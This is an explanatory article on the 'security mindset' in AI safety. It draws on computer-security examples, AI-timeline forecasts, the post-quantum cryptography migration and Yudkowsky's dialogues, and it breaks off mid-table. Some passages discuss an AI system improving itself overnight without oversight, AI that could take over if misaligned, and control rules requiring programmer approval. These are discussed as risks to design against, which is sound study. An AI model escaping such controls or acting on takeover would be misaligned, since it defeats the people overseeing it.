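# The security mindset in AI safety: planning for fast progress that is unlikely but high-risk

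## What the security mindset is and how a plan differs from a forecast

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could fail, or how someone could make it fail, and of trusting the system only for stated reasons. The term comes from computer security. In AI safety, writers use it to support two claims. The first is that builders of advanced AI should work as if something were searching their system for flaws. The second is that governments, companies and researchers should prepare for very fast AI progress even if slower progress is more likely. Fast progress here means AI surpassing human experts in most fields within a few years, for example because AI takes over AI research.

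### Making things work and making them fail

The usual starting point is *The Security Mindset* (2008), a short essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. It begins with an ant farm, a children's kit that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card from the box, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a stranger wrote on the card. The essay's next example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

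Both products work as long as everyone uses them as the designer intended. Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, which does not come naturally to most people. The essay also describes a student in a University of Washington security course who collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. She wondered who else could collect a car that way, while an ordinary customer would have enjoyed the convenience.

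The computer scientist Ed Felten explained why anyone should care about misdirected ants in a reply, *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A harmless failure, in Felten's sense, is an oddity that an outsider can cause but that does no direct damage. His example is companies that sent email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have worked out in advance which messages might end up there, or they could have fixed the problem without working that out. Felten prefers the second approach because it does not depend on the defender being cleverer than every attacker.

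That advice is easy to follow for a return address. It takes far more work in a system with thousands of odd behaviours, and practitioners do not agree on where the habit should stop. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, found no common definition of the term. They interviewed 21 security professionals who strongly identified with it, and sorted their accounts into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them for flaws, and evaluating whether the flaws matter. The interviewees mostly liked having the mindset, though some reported strained relationships and pressure on their mental health. Since they chose the label themselves, the study is better evidence of how such people think than of whether their thinking makes systems safer.

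The part of the definition about stated reasons draws most on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes the mindset from "ordinary paranoia", the practice of imagining particular attacks and blocking each one.

### Accidents and opponents

Readers of Schneier's essay quickly objected that good engineers study failure too. One gave the example of a bolt, which a careful designer may want to snap under stress before the expensive casting it holds does. The objection is reasonable, and it shows that the contrast between "work" and "fail" is too simple. A distinction between kinds of failure still holds, and Schneier (2001) had already drawn it in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. A reliable program has to cope with random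 errors and mistakes, while a secure program has to cope with an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst moment. Schneier calls the first task programming Murphy's computer and the second, in a phrase borrowed from Anderson and Roger Needham, programming Satan's computer.

Suppose a part gives a wrong result on one in a million random inputs. At a thousand uses a day, it fails about once in three years. If an equally reliable second part with independent faults checks the first, the two fail together about once in a trillion uses, which is ample protection against accidents. Now suppose an opponent has found a bad input and can use it at will. The first part fails every time, and the second helps only if no input defeats both. The one-in-a-million figure is an average over random inputs, so it doesn't apply when an opponent chooses them.

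Biham, Carmeli and Shamir, in *Bug Attacks* (2008), worked out a case far more extreme than one in a million. A 64-bit processor can multiply $2^{128}$ different pairs of numbers, too many for anyone to test. Imagine that it gets exactly one pair wrong, $a$ times $b$. By their estimate, a random number of the size they assume for encryption (1,024 bits) contains both $a$ and $b$ with a probability of about $2^{-120}$, or one in a trillion trillion trillion. Accident will never expose the fault. Yet it can be enough to break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on keeping two prime numbers, $p$ and the larger $q$, secret while publishing their product $n$. The attack runs as follows:

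1. The attacker composes a scrambled message $C$ close to $\sqrt{n}$, which puts it between $p$ and $q$, and plants $a$ and $b$ among its digits.
2. The target computer decrypts $C$ by a common shortcut, working separately with the remainder after division by $p$ and the remainder after division by $q$. Because $C$ is larger than $p$, the division scrambles it, and $a$ and $b$ almost certainly disappear. Because $C$ is smaller than $q$, they survive in the other half.
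3. The computer squares both remainders. In the $q$ half it has to multiply $a$ by $b$, and gets it wrong.
4. The combined answer, $\hat{M}$, is therefore right with respect to $p$ and wrong with respect to $q$. The attacker computes $\hat{M}^e - C$, where $e$ is a published part of the key. The result is divisible by $p$ but not by $q$, so its greatest common divisor with $n$ is $p$, and the secret is out.

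The attack needs only one well-chosen message, provided that the attacker knows of the bug and can see the decrypted output. Biham and colleagues showed what an opponent could do with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion-trillion flaw, but they knew of no one who had carried out such an attack.

Defences against accidents also differ from defences against opponents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) compares two ways of protecting a message. With a checksum, the sender computes a short number from the message by a public rule, and the receiver repeats the computation to check whether noise has corrupted the message. This is useless against an opponent, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. A message authentication code does the same job with a secret key, which the opponent lacks. Safety and security sometimes conflict. A lock that opens when the power fails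 lets people escape a fire, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power.

Security people call the opponent in these examples an adversary. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), limits the term in its glossary to individuals, groups, organizations and governments that do harm or intend to. AI safety needs a broader definition that covers anyone or anything that searches for a system's flaws in order to exploit them, and leaves open whether an AI system could be an adversary. Adversaries have a standing advantage. Michael Wildpaner writes in the foreword to Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* that defenders have to protect against every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one weakness.

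Taken at face value, that would justify endless worry. The usual remedy is a threat model, which states what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can be expected to do. (The entry for *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence.) The car dealership is protecting customers' cars from a thief who can learn a customer's name and walk up to the desk, so asking for identification looks like a sensible fix. The model may leave out thieves with a tow truck, in which case everyone knows that the dealership has accepted that risk. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a university course page, presents threat modelling in much this spirit, as a way to harness a habit of mind that otherwise leads people to see strange risks everywhere.

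It is not always clear whether a problem with AI belongs to security or safety. Lin and colleagues classify by intent, so a hacker who manipulates a model is a security problem, while a model with badly specified objectives is a safety problem because the harm is accidental. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, disputes that division because a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways to pursue whatever it is optimizing, which strains the design much as an intelligent attacker would. Much of the argument about the design claim depends on which description fits.

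### Mode, median and tail

A person's timelines are their estimates of when AI will reach some stated level. They are most informative when given as a probability for each period. The mode is the most probable year, and the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. The tails are the unlikely but possible outcomes at either end of the distribution.

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reported a real example in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The estimates belong to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and they concern AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The 80% range, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability,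 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the estimates by US presidential term:

| When such AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 28% |
| The next term (to January 2033) | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

The most likely year has a 73% chance of passing without the event because the curve climbs steeply to its peak and then falls slowly over decades. Most of the probability therefore comes after the peak, even though no single later year is as likely. The mode also depends on how time is divided. The most likely year falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one.

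In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians. In a distribution of this shape the median is later than the mode, so that comparison would show a delay even if no forecast had changed. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, from 2028 to December 2030. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. The April figures still illustrate the shape of the distribution well.

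Whether an early date counts as a tail depends on whose distribution one uses. Ord forecasts a somewhat different milestone, which is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. That puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 below 10%, whereas Kokotajlo's curve peaks around then.

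### From a forecast to a plan

A forecaster's job is done once they have reported the whole probability distribution over years, but a planner still has to choose what to do and live with that choice whichever year turns out to be correct. The planner therefore wants a set of actions that would work tolerably well across the range of years.

The median alone is a poor guide because precautions have a lead time, the time between deciding on a precaution and having it in place. If a precaution's lead time is just under three years, an organisation that started in spring 2026 would finish around January 2029. Kokotajlo's spring figures gave a 28% chance that the AI would arrive before then. An organisation that waited until the start of 2030, the median year, would finish around January 2033, and the chance that the AI would arrive before then was 63%.

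Taking precautions early can also do harm. In the newsletter *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) considers a massive increase in security at the leading AI companies, strict enough to make work there unpleasant. This is worth having if timelines are short. If they are long, it slows progress for years, and the companies may find strict security so onerous that they abandon it altogether. Deciding whether to do this therefore requires an estimate of the harm from acting too early and too late, as well as a forecast. Two people may agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about the plan. People whose medians are eight years apart may also agree to start the same precaution today.

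People also disagree about what "tolerably" should mean. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, or to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good.

### Two claims under one name

The claim about design and the claim about dates are both reasons not to dismiss something because it is improbable, but they rest on different grounds. An adversary deliberately looks for inputs that make a system fail, so the low probability of those inputs occurring by chance is the wrong number to use. No one is similarly choosing the year in which the world is least prepared. AI companies may bring the date forward by racing each other, but a forecaster can allow for that, so the 28% needs no correction for an adversary. A case for preparing has to rest on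 how bad an unprepared arrival would be, how long the precautions take and what they cost. It is a mistake to treat an early date as certain merely because it is possible, as one might treat a flaw that an adversary could exploit.

A person can therefore accept either claim without the other. Someone who expects AI to match top experts only in 2060 can still think its designers should assume an adversary, though the designers would have longer to get the design right. An economist who finds talk of adversarial AI confused may still look at a 28% chance within one presidential term and want unemployment insurance ready in time. The examples of dramatic change in Ord's essay include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The second could happen even with systems that do exactly what their owners ask.

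## How computer security prepares for an attack that may never come

Security engineers are replacing much of the encryption that protects internet traffic because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one yet. Experts disagree about when anyone will, and some think it may never happen. The replacement is going ahead anyway, with published standards and government deadlines, while people argue publicly about how much the uncertain date should matter.

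### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Each user publishes one key and keeps a matching private one. A related technique, the digital signature, lets the holder of a private key prove that a message or software update is genuine. Both techniques depend on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knew when they were designed, infeasible to reverse. For RSA, reversing the calculation means recovering two secret primes from their product. RSA's main rival, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. The simplest form of that problem is to find $d$ given $x$, $p$ and the remainder when $x^d$ is divided by $p$.

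In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Such a computer stores information in qubits, which follow the laws of quantum mechanics. It would help with very few mathematical problems, but the two behind public-key encryption are among them. In *Quantum Computing Risk & Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson rejects the common descriptions of a quantum computer as a faster computer or as one that tries every answer at once. Today's machines have around 100 qubits, and Aumasson calls them research prototypes of no practical interest yet.

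US officials call a quantum computer big enough to break widely used cryptography a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer." The definition in OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, covers both decrypting data protected by many common methods and defeating the checks computers use to verify who they are communicating with.

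Encryption in which both sides already share a key would remain secure, because a quantum computer could only modestly speed up the search for the key. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, estimates that finding a 128-bit key would take about $2^{106}$ operations, even on a quantum computer that could run as many steps in a row as a present-day computer does in a decade. Engineers therefore know which parts of their systems they need to replace.

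Replacements already exist for the cryptography that a quantum computer could break. NIST began a public competition in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. These methods are called post-quantum cryptography, but they run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, an alternative signature method, relies on hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint.

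The main drawback of post-quantum signatures is their size. According to Aumasson's figures, an elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, an ML-DSA signature 2,420 and an SLH-DSA signature 7,856. Engineers designed many internet protocols assuming that signatures would be tiny.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Security people call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data that would still matter by then. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting such data. A defender who waits for that computer before switching to new encryption will be years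 too late to protect the data attackers have already recorded.

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the timing into an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years the migration will take, and $z$ the number of years until the machine exists. Data is exposed if

$$x + y > z.$$

If a hospital group began its migration at the start of 2026 and needs six years to finish, it will send its last vulnerable message at the end of 2031. Its records must stay secret for seven years, so that message must stay secret until the end of 2038. If the machine arrives before 2039, some of the group's data will be exposed.

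The value of $z$ is uncertain, but the inequality treats it as known. A planner with a probability distribution over arrival dates can calculate how likely $z$ is to be less than 13 and how much an attacker could read in each case. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Exposure is how many years' worth of messages an attacker could read while those messages still had to be secret.

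| Machine arrives | Assumed probability | Exposure if migration takes six years | Exposure if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2031 | 10% | 8 years of messages | 5 years |
| Start of 2036 | 20% | 3 years | None |
| After 2039, or never | 70% | None | None |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |

The attacker will most likely read nothing in time, but halving the migration time still cuts the average exposure by almost two thirds. No plan made in 2026 could reduce that exposure to zero, because a machine that arrived at the start of 2031 would decrypt messages from 2024 and 2025 that an attacker may already have.

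Signatures have a different deadline because a forgery works only while people still rely on the signature scheme. There is usually nothing to gain from recording signatures now, so $x$ is zero. Hardware is an exception because some devices cannot change the code that checks their software updates after they leave the factory, according to the trade publication MeriTalk's account of NIST's plans. An electricity meter of this kind, built in 2028 to last 15 years, needs a check that will stay secure until 2043.

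### Valsorda's question

Until 2026, the usual target for finishing the migration was 2035. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography packages, had been drafting an article saying that engineers should deploy post-quantum key exchange at once but take their time redesigning protocols for larger signatures. In April, Valsorda publicly abandoned that position.

Two papers had appeared within about a week. In one, Google sharply lowered its estimate of the resources needed to break the 256-bit elliptic curves in common use, describing an attack that would take minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits. The other, from Oratomic, estimated that a slower machine made of neutral atoms could need as few as 10,000. Physical qubits are error-prone, and a quantum computer has to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit, so better error correction reduces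 the total even if the hardware doesn't improve. Valsorda thought the hardware, the algorithms and the error correction were all improving together. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google had meanwhile set 2029 as their deadline, earlier than anyone before them. The internet company Cloudflare is also aiming for that year.

These estimates describe what a machine would need, but give little indication of how soon anyone can build one. Aumasson points out that Oratomic described no hardware. An experiment in 2025 held 6,100 atomic qubits, but it didn't entangle them or correct their errors, so Aumasson does not count it as a quantum computer.

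A lack of impressive demonstrations from quantum computers would be little comfort, because small results and large ones may come close together once error correction works at all. Valsorda quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion.

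Valsorda admits to not understanding the physics in the two papers, but the argument does not depend on it. Valsorda argues roughly that credible experts say such a machine could exist by about 2030. Engineers can justify migrating now without being confident that it will exist by then, but to justify waiting they must be sure that it won't. Someone outside the field has no good basis for putting the chance below 1% when people inside it are giving warnings, and 1% is far too much risk to take with other people's security. Valsorda writes that it would be "completely irrelevant" even if the most likely outcome were no such machine in our lifetimes, because users need more than better-than-even odds of being secure.

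Cryptographers are used to odds far smaller than 1%. A footnote describes a reviewer who objected to a design in which an attacker who had done an enormous amount of work ($2^{64}$ operations) would succeed with a probability of $2^{-29}$, or one in 537 million. Valsorda thought the reviewer was right, because the usual target is $2^{-32}$, about one in 4.3 billion, which is 43 million times less likely than a 1% chance.

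The comparison explains why cryptographers react as they do, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend. A designer can usually get from $2^{-29}$ to $2^{-32}$ by adding a few bits, at almost no cost, but engineers can't lower the chance that somebody builds a quantum computer. They can only reduce the damage by migrating, and doing that by 2029 costs a good deal more than doing it by 2035. The abandoned draft would have given engineers time to rework their protocols. Valsorda says they will now have to force large signatures into places designed for small ones.

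Valsorda does weigh the burden of a precaution elsewhere in the same article, when he discusses hybrid signatures. A hybrid signature combines an old method with a new one, so that a forger has to break both. It would protect users if someone found a way to break ML-DSA on an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrived, and nobody can be 100% sure that this won't happen either. Valsorda nevertheless rejects hybrid signatures because he thinks they would take time and add complexity for a benefit that now looks too small. He may well be right, but his decision rests on a judgement about the likelihood of such a break and the burden of guarding against it. Asking only "can you be sure it won't happen?" would have led him to favour the hybrid. That question is a useful reply to people who dismiss a risk because it is not the most likely outcome, but it doesn't settle which of several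 unlikely disasters to prepare for. That choice depends on the burden of each precaution and how much loss it prevents.

### What governments ordered

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which gives "harvest now, decrypt later" as one of its reasons. Federal agencies must move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Separate rules cover national security systems. Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the work. The order also calls for a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

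On 27 October NIST (2026) announced the final version of Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), or IR 8547, the technical roadmap that goes with the order. NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. Help Net Security explains that the owner of the data may keep using a deprecated method but has to assess the risk and accept it. Once a method is disallowed, NIST's standards prohibit its use. The British timetable is similar. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, Britain's cyber security agency recommends that organisations finish planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the migration by 2035.

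None of these dates would satisfy Valsorda's test. An agency that meets the American deadline on its last day could still send a vulnerable message in December 2030. If that message has to stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if no machine can break it before the end of 2040. The governments have accepted some risk in return for a schedule they think agencies can keep.

Agencies may not be able to keep even this schedule. NIST says that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption. Counting from August 2024, full adoption would come between 2034 and 2044. MeriTalk also reports that a Government Accountability Office audit of 24 large agencies found that none had fully completed all three basic preparations: an inventory of vulnerable cryptography, an estimate of the funding needed, and tests of the new methods.

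### What the sceptics would do

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has bet against the arrival of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035. Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design SLH-DSA, says nobody knows when one will exist: "Could be 2030, 2060, 2300, or never." When pressed for an opinion, he says he expects none before 2036 and sees no need to panic. Given their expertise, it is unlikely that either misunderstands what is at stake.

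A bet like this tests a forecast, so even if Green wins, the people who hurried could still have been right to hurry, just as a homeowner can be right to insure a house that never burns down. Aumasson tells the audience not to panic, but still advises organisations to list where they use cryptography, rank their systems by risk and cost, and require anything newly deployed to be post-quantum.

Under Mosca's inequality, the disagreement about dates matters more for signatures than for key exchange. Even if Aumasson is right and no machine arrives before 2036, data that must stay secret for seven years needs new encryption by the start of 2029, about when Google intends to be finished. Aumasson and Valsorda therefore arrive at much the same plan for key exchange. For signatures, $x$ is zero, so engineers have until 2036 on Aumasson's forecast, enough time to redesign protocols properly, but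 only three years on Valsorda's.

### The danger of moving to something worse

Moving quickly is also risky because researchers have had less time to find flaws in a new scheme. SIKE was one of the more admired entries in NIST's competition, with unusually small keys and a mathematical basis that dated from 2011. NIST moved it into a further round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, based partly on a theorem from 1997, that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. An organisation that had replaced its old encryption with SIKE alone would have become vulnerable to ordinary computers, which could not break the old encryption.

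HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Neither scheme had become a standard, so one can also take both cases as evidence that the vetting works. But the cost of finding a flaw fell between the two cases, so surviving two years of review is now weaker evidence that a scheme is secure.

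On 30 November, Anthropic reported that its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of operations it needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had thought possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by an independent panel of cryptographers, explains that the new attack is vastly slower than the old ones at the sizes people use. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take it far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems.

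CIRG advised everyone to continue the migration, because a quantum computer far smaller than this attack requires could break the existing methods. It also recommended hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems designed so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Opinion on hybrids is divided. NIST regards them as a temporary measure because they add cost, complexity and security risks. SIKE is an example in their favour. Google and Cloudflare combined it with an elliptic-curve method when they tried it on real web traffic in 2019, so the break in 2022 did not by itself expose what people had sent.

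Two days after the lattice result, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration from the old encryption immediately. It did not say what the companies had found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda inferred from the list of acceptable stopgaps that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin note that this claim does not appear in the guidance.

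Public evidence also supported this. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum had posted a faster attack on elliptic curves in October that builds on an AI result in complexity theory and needs no quantum computer. They gave no concrete estimate of the computation needed to break P-256, the most widely used curve, and nobody has publicly recovered a key.

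Google and Mozilla are moving away from the P-256 elliptic curve without waiting for an attack. Google said that after 15 March Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on the curve. A little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). In the same article, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that the browser makers believe P-256 can be broken in practice today.

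An organisation that had already moved to ML-KEM and ML-DSA because of quantum computers was in a much better position that week. No quantum computer was in sight, and the move helped for a reason that few people had planned for. The week's events gave less support to treating the new schemes as a permanent solution. On 3 December NIST (2026) repeated its confidence in the standards and called for a faster migration. It also wants to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI can now do, but has not yet published new dates.

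Mallory Knodel (2026) took a calmer view the same day in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Knodel thinks there is plenty of time to continue the migration and change course where necessary, and attributes much of the alarm to rumours that spread before Anthropic published. Knodel says cryptographers have long assumed that their algorithms will one day fail and have built procedures for replacing them.

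### What happened when the warning was clear

Those procedures have a mixed record. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers this fingerprint instead of the whole file, so it is safe only if nobody can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in MD5's inner workings, and in August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions. By then, a stronger replacement, SHA-256, had been available for about two years.

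In 2008 another group used some 200 PlayStation consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. They had a commercial authority sign the first, an ordinary website certificate. The signature was also valid for the second, which would have let them impersonate almost any secure website.

Even so, one of Microsoft's licensing services kept using MD5. The makers of Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in the Middle East in 2012, used the same kind of trick against it to get a certificate that made their program look like Microsoft's own software, so Windows computers accepted it as an update. The cryptographer Marc Stevens examined the certificate and found that Flame's makers had used their own unpublished collision method.

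Eight years after MD5 was publicly broken, with a free replacement available throughout, one forgotten service at one of the world's largest software companies was enough for the attack to work. Replacing MD5 meant finding every place that still used it, and nobody had found this one. Doubts about the threat played no part in the delay. The present migration is much larger. Valsorda recalls that even the change from SHA-1, MD5's successor, to SHA-256 "took forever", although it was far less disruptive than the present one.

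The unpublished method suggests that defenders may get no public warning of an attack. The people with the best attack had no reason to announce it, and the first owner of a large quantum computer may have no reason to either. Aumasson argues that nobody would use such a machine to steal bitcoins, because it would be worth much more as a secret.

### A defined threat and a known remedy

This problem is unusually manageable. The threat is simple to describe. An attacker with a quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm could decrypt recorded traffic or forge signatures. Engineers know which cryptographic methods that computer would break, and they can inventory them and test whether a server has switched to the replacements. Those replacements already exist, and they work the same way no matter who builds the computer or when. This is why people who disagree by decades about the date can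 give such similar advice.

Some problems that fast AI progress raises have this form. A company that wants to stop thieves from copying its most capable model knows what it is protecting and roughly from whom, and it can buy or build much of what it needs. A copied model is also like harvested data, because the company cannot take it back.

The central problem in AI safety is harder to plan for than a quantum attack on encryption. Nobody can write a one-sentence threat model that covers both an AI system pursuing goals its designers never intended and an economy in which half of all workers have lost their jobs. The first threat also has no equivalent of ML-KEM, a published method that companies can install by a deadline and outsiders can check. NIST can estimate $y$, the length of a migration, from earlier migrations, and its estimate of 10 to 20 years is discouraging but usable. For an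 AI system more capable than its designers, $y$ includes the time needed to invent a remedy, and nobody has a record of earlier cases from which to estimate that.

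## The case for designing AI as if it faced an adversary

Designers of an AI system more capable than themselves cannot expect to list every way it might go wrong. In two fictional dialogues from 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that designers should reduce the number of things that have to be true for the system to be safe, rather than rely on such a list even if they had one.

### Fewer assumptions

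Both dialogues are conversations between Amber, a philanthropist and investor, and Coral, a computer security professional who argues Yudkowsky's side. In the first, which MIRI published, Coral divides the security mindset into two halves. The easier half is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is looking for mistakes in one's own reasons for thinking the system safe.

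Coral's example is a computer that has to check its users' passwords. A programmer who keeps them all in a file may worry that a thief will read it, and so hide it in a protected part of the disk. In case that isn't enough, the programmer also encrypts the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must also be hidden somewhere on the machine. Amber thinks this is still an improvement, because the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why the programmer shouldn't use seven keys in seven places.

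The seven hiding places do not fail independently. A thief who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can collect the other keys the same way. The chance that all seven fail together is therefore higher than the one in ten million it would be if each had an independent 10% chance of failing.

Coral's solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is infeasible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can still hash common passwords and look for matches, so the programmer adds a different piece of random text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. The thief then can't prepare one table of guesses and use it on every account.

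Safety now depends on nobody being able to reverse the hash, rather than on keeping the file secret. Cryptographers around the world have tried to reverse the standard hashes, whereas perhaps only one programmer has ever tested the hiding place. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash is weak. Extra layers are welcome once there is a main defence that ought to work by itself, provided that they don't make the system harder to understand. Sometimes an extra layer even weakens the system. *AI safety mindset* gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine, whose designers added a wheel that sent each letter back through the others for a second scrambling. As a side effect, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

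*Security Mindset* (2022) describes a real client with the habits of Coral's programmer. Its pseudonymous author, elspood, has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. Every year elspood tested the client's systems and reported the same flaw, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types code into a form, the website displays it on a page, and other visitors' browsers run it. Each time, the client wrote a more complicated filter to recognise the latest attack, and elspood got past the filter with a new attack. The proper fix is to encode whatever users type so that browsers always treat it as text.

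Elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry needed many examples of this flaw before it understood the fix. The method is harder to apply to AI because elspood expects that the first real example of some AI failures could be fatal. Researchers would therefore have to find the equivalent of hashing by studying failures they have only imagined. An exercise elspood used with software teams might help researchers practise this. For every feature a team described, it also had to describe three ways to abuse it, such as ordering something for minus $100 and asking for a refund.

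Even with plenty of real examples, elspood found lasting, general solutions for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications, and most of these solutions took a dangerous ability away from developers. Elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits. Elspood also calls formal proof necessary for real assurance but "provably impossible" because of the halting problem, a theorem that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This goes too far, since the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers do write them. The harder problem for AI is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "does what people want".

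Yudkowsky's example of removing an assumption concerns the speed of AI progress. He was discussing how to keep an AI system from improving itself too far overnight, with nobody watching, and the other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, stop until a programmer approves it. Then it doesn't matter whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. The system should also wait for permission before using a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing the ability and intervening in time.

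The stopping rule works only if the measurement is accurate and the system does stop. Yudkowsky accepts this, but would rather worry about a design that might malfunction than about one that does harm when it works as intended. A designer may be able to make one system safe regardless of the speed of progress, but a government that needs three years to prepare for mass unemployment still depends on that speed.

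### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once the company has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral to give him some tips, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to even 10% would be valuable.

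Coral replies that effort doesn't add percentage points. It multiplies the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the odds against Mr. Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If $p$ is the chance of success, doubling the odds changes it to

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

| Chance of success | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
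|---|---|---|
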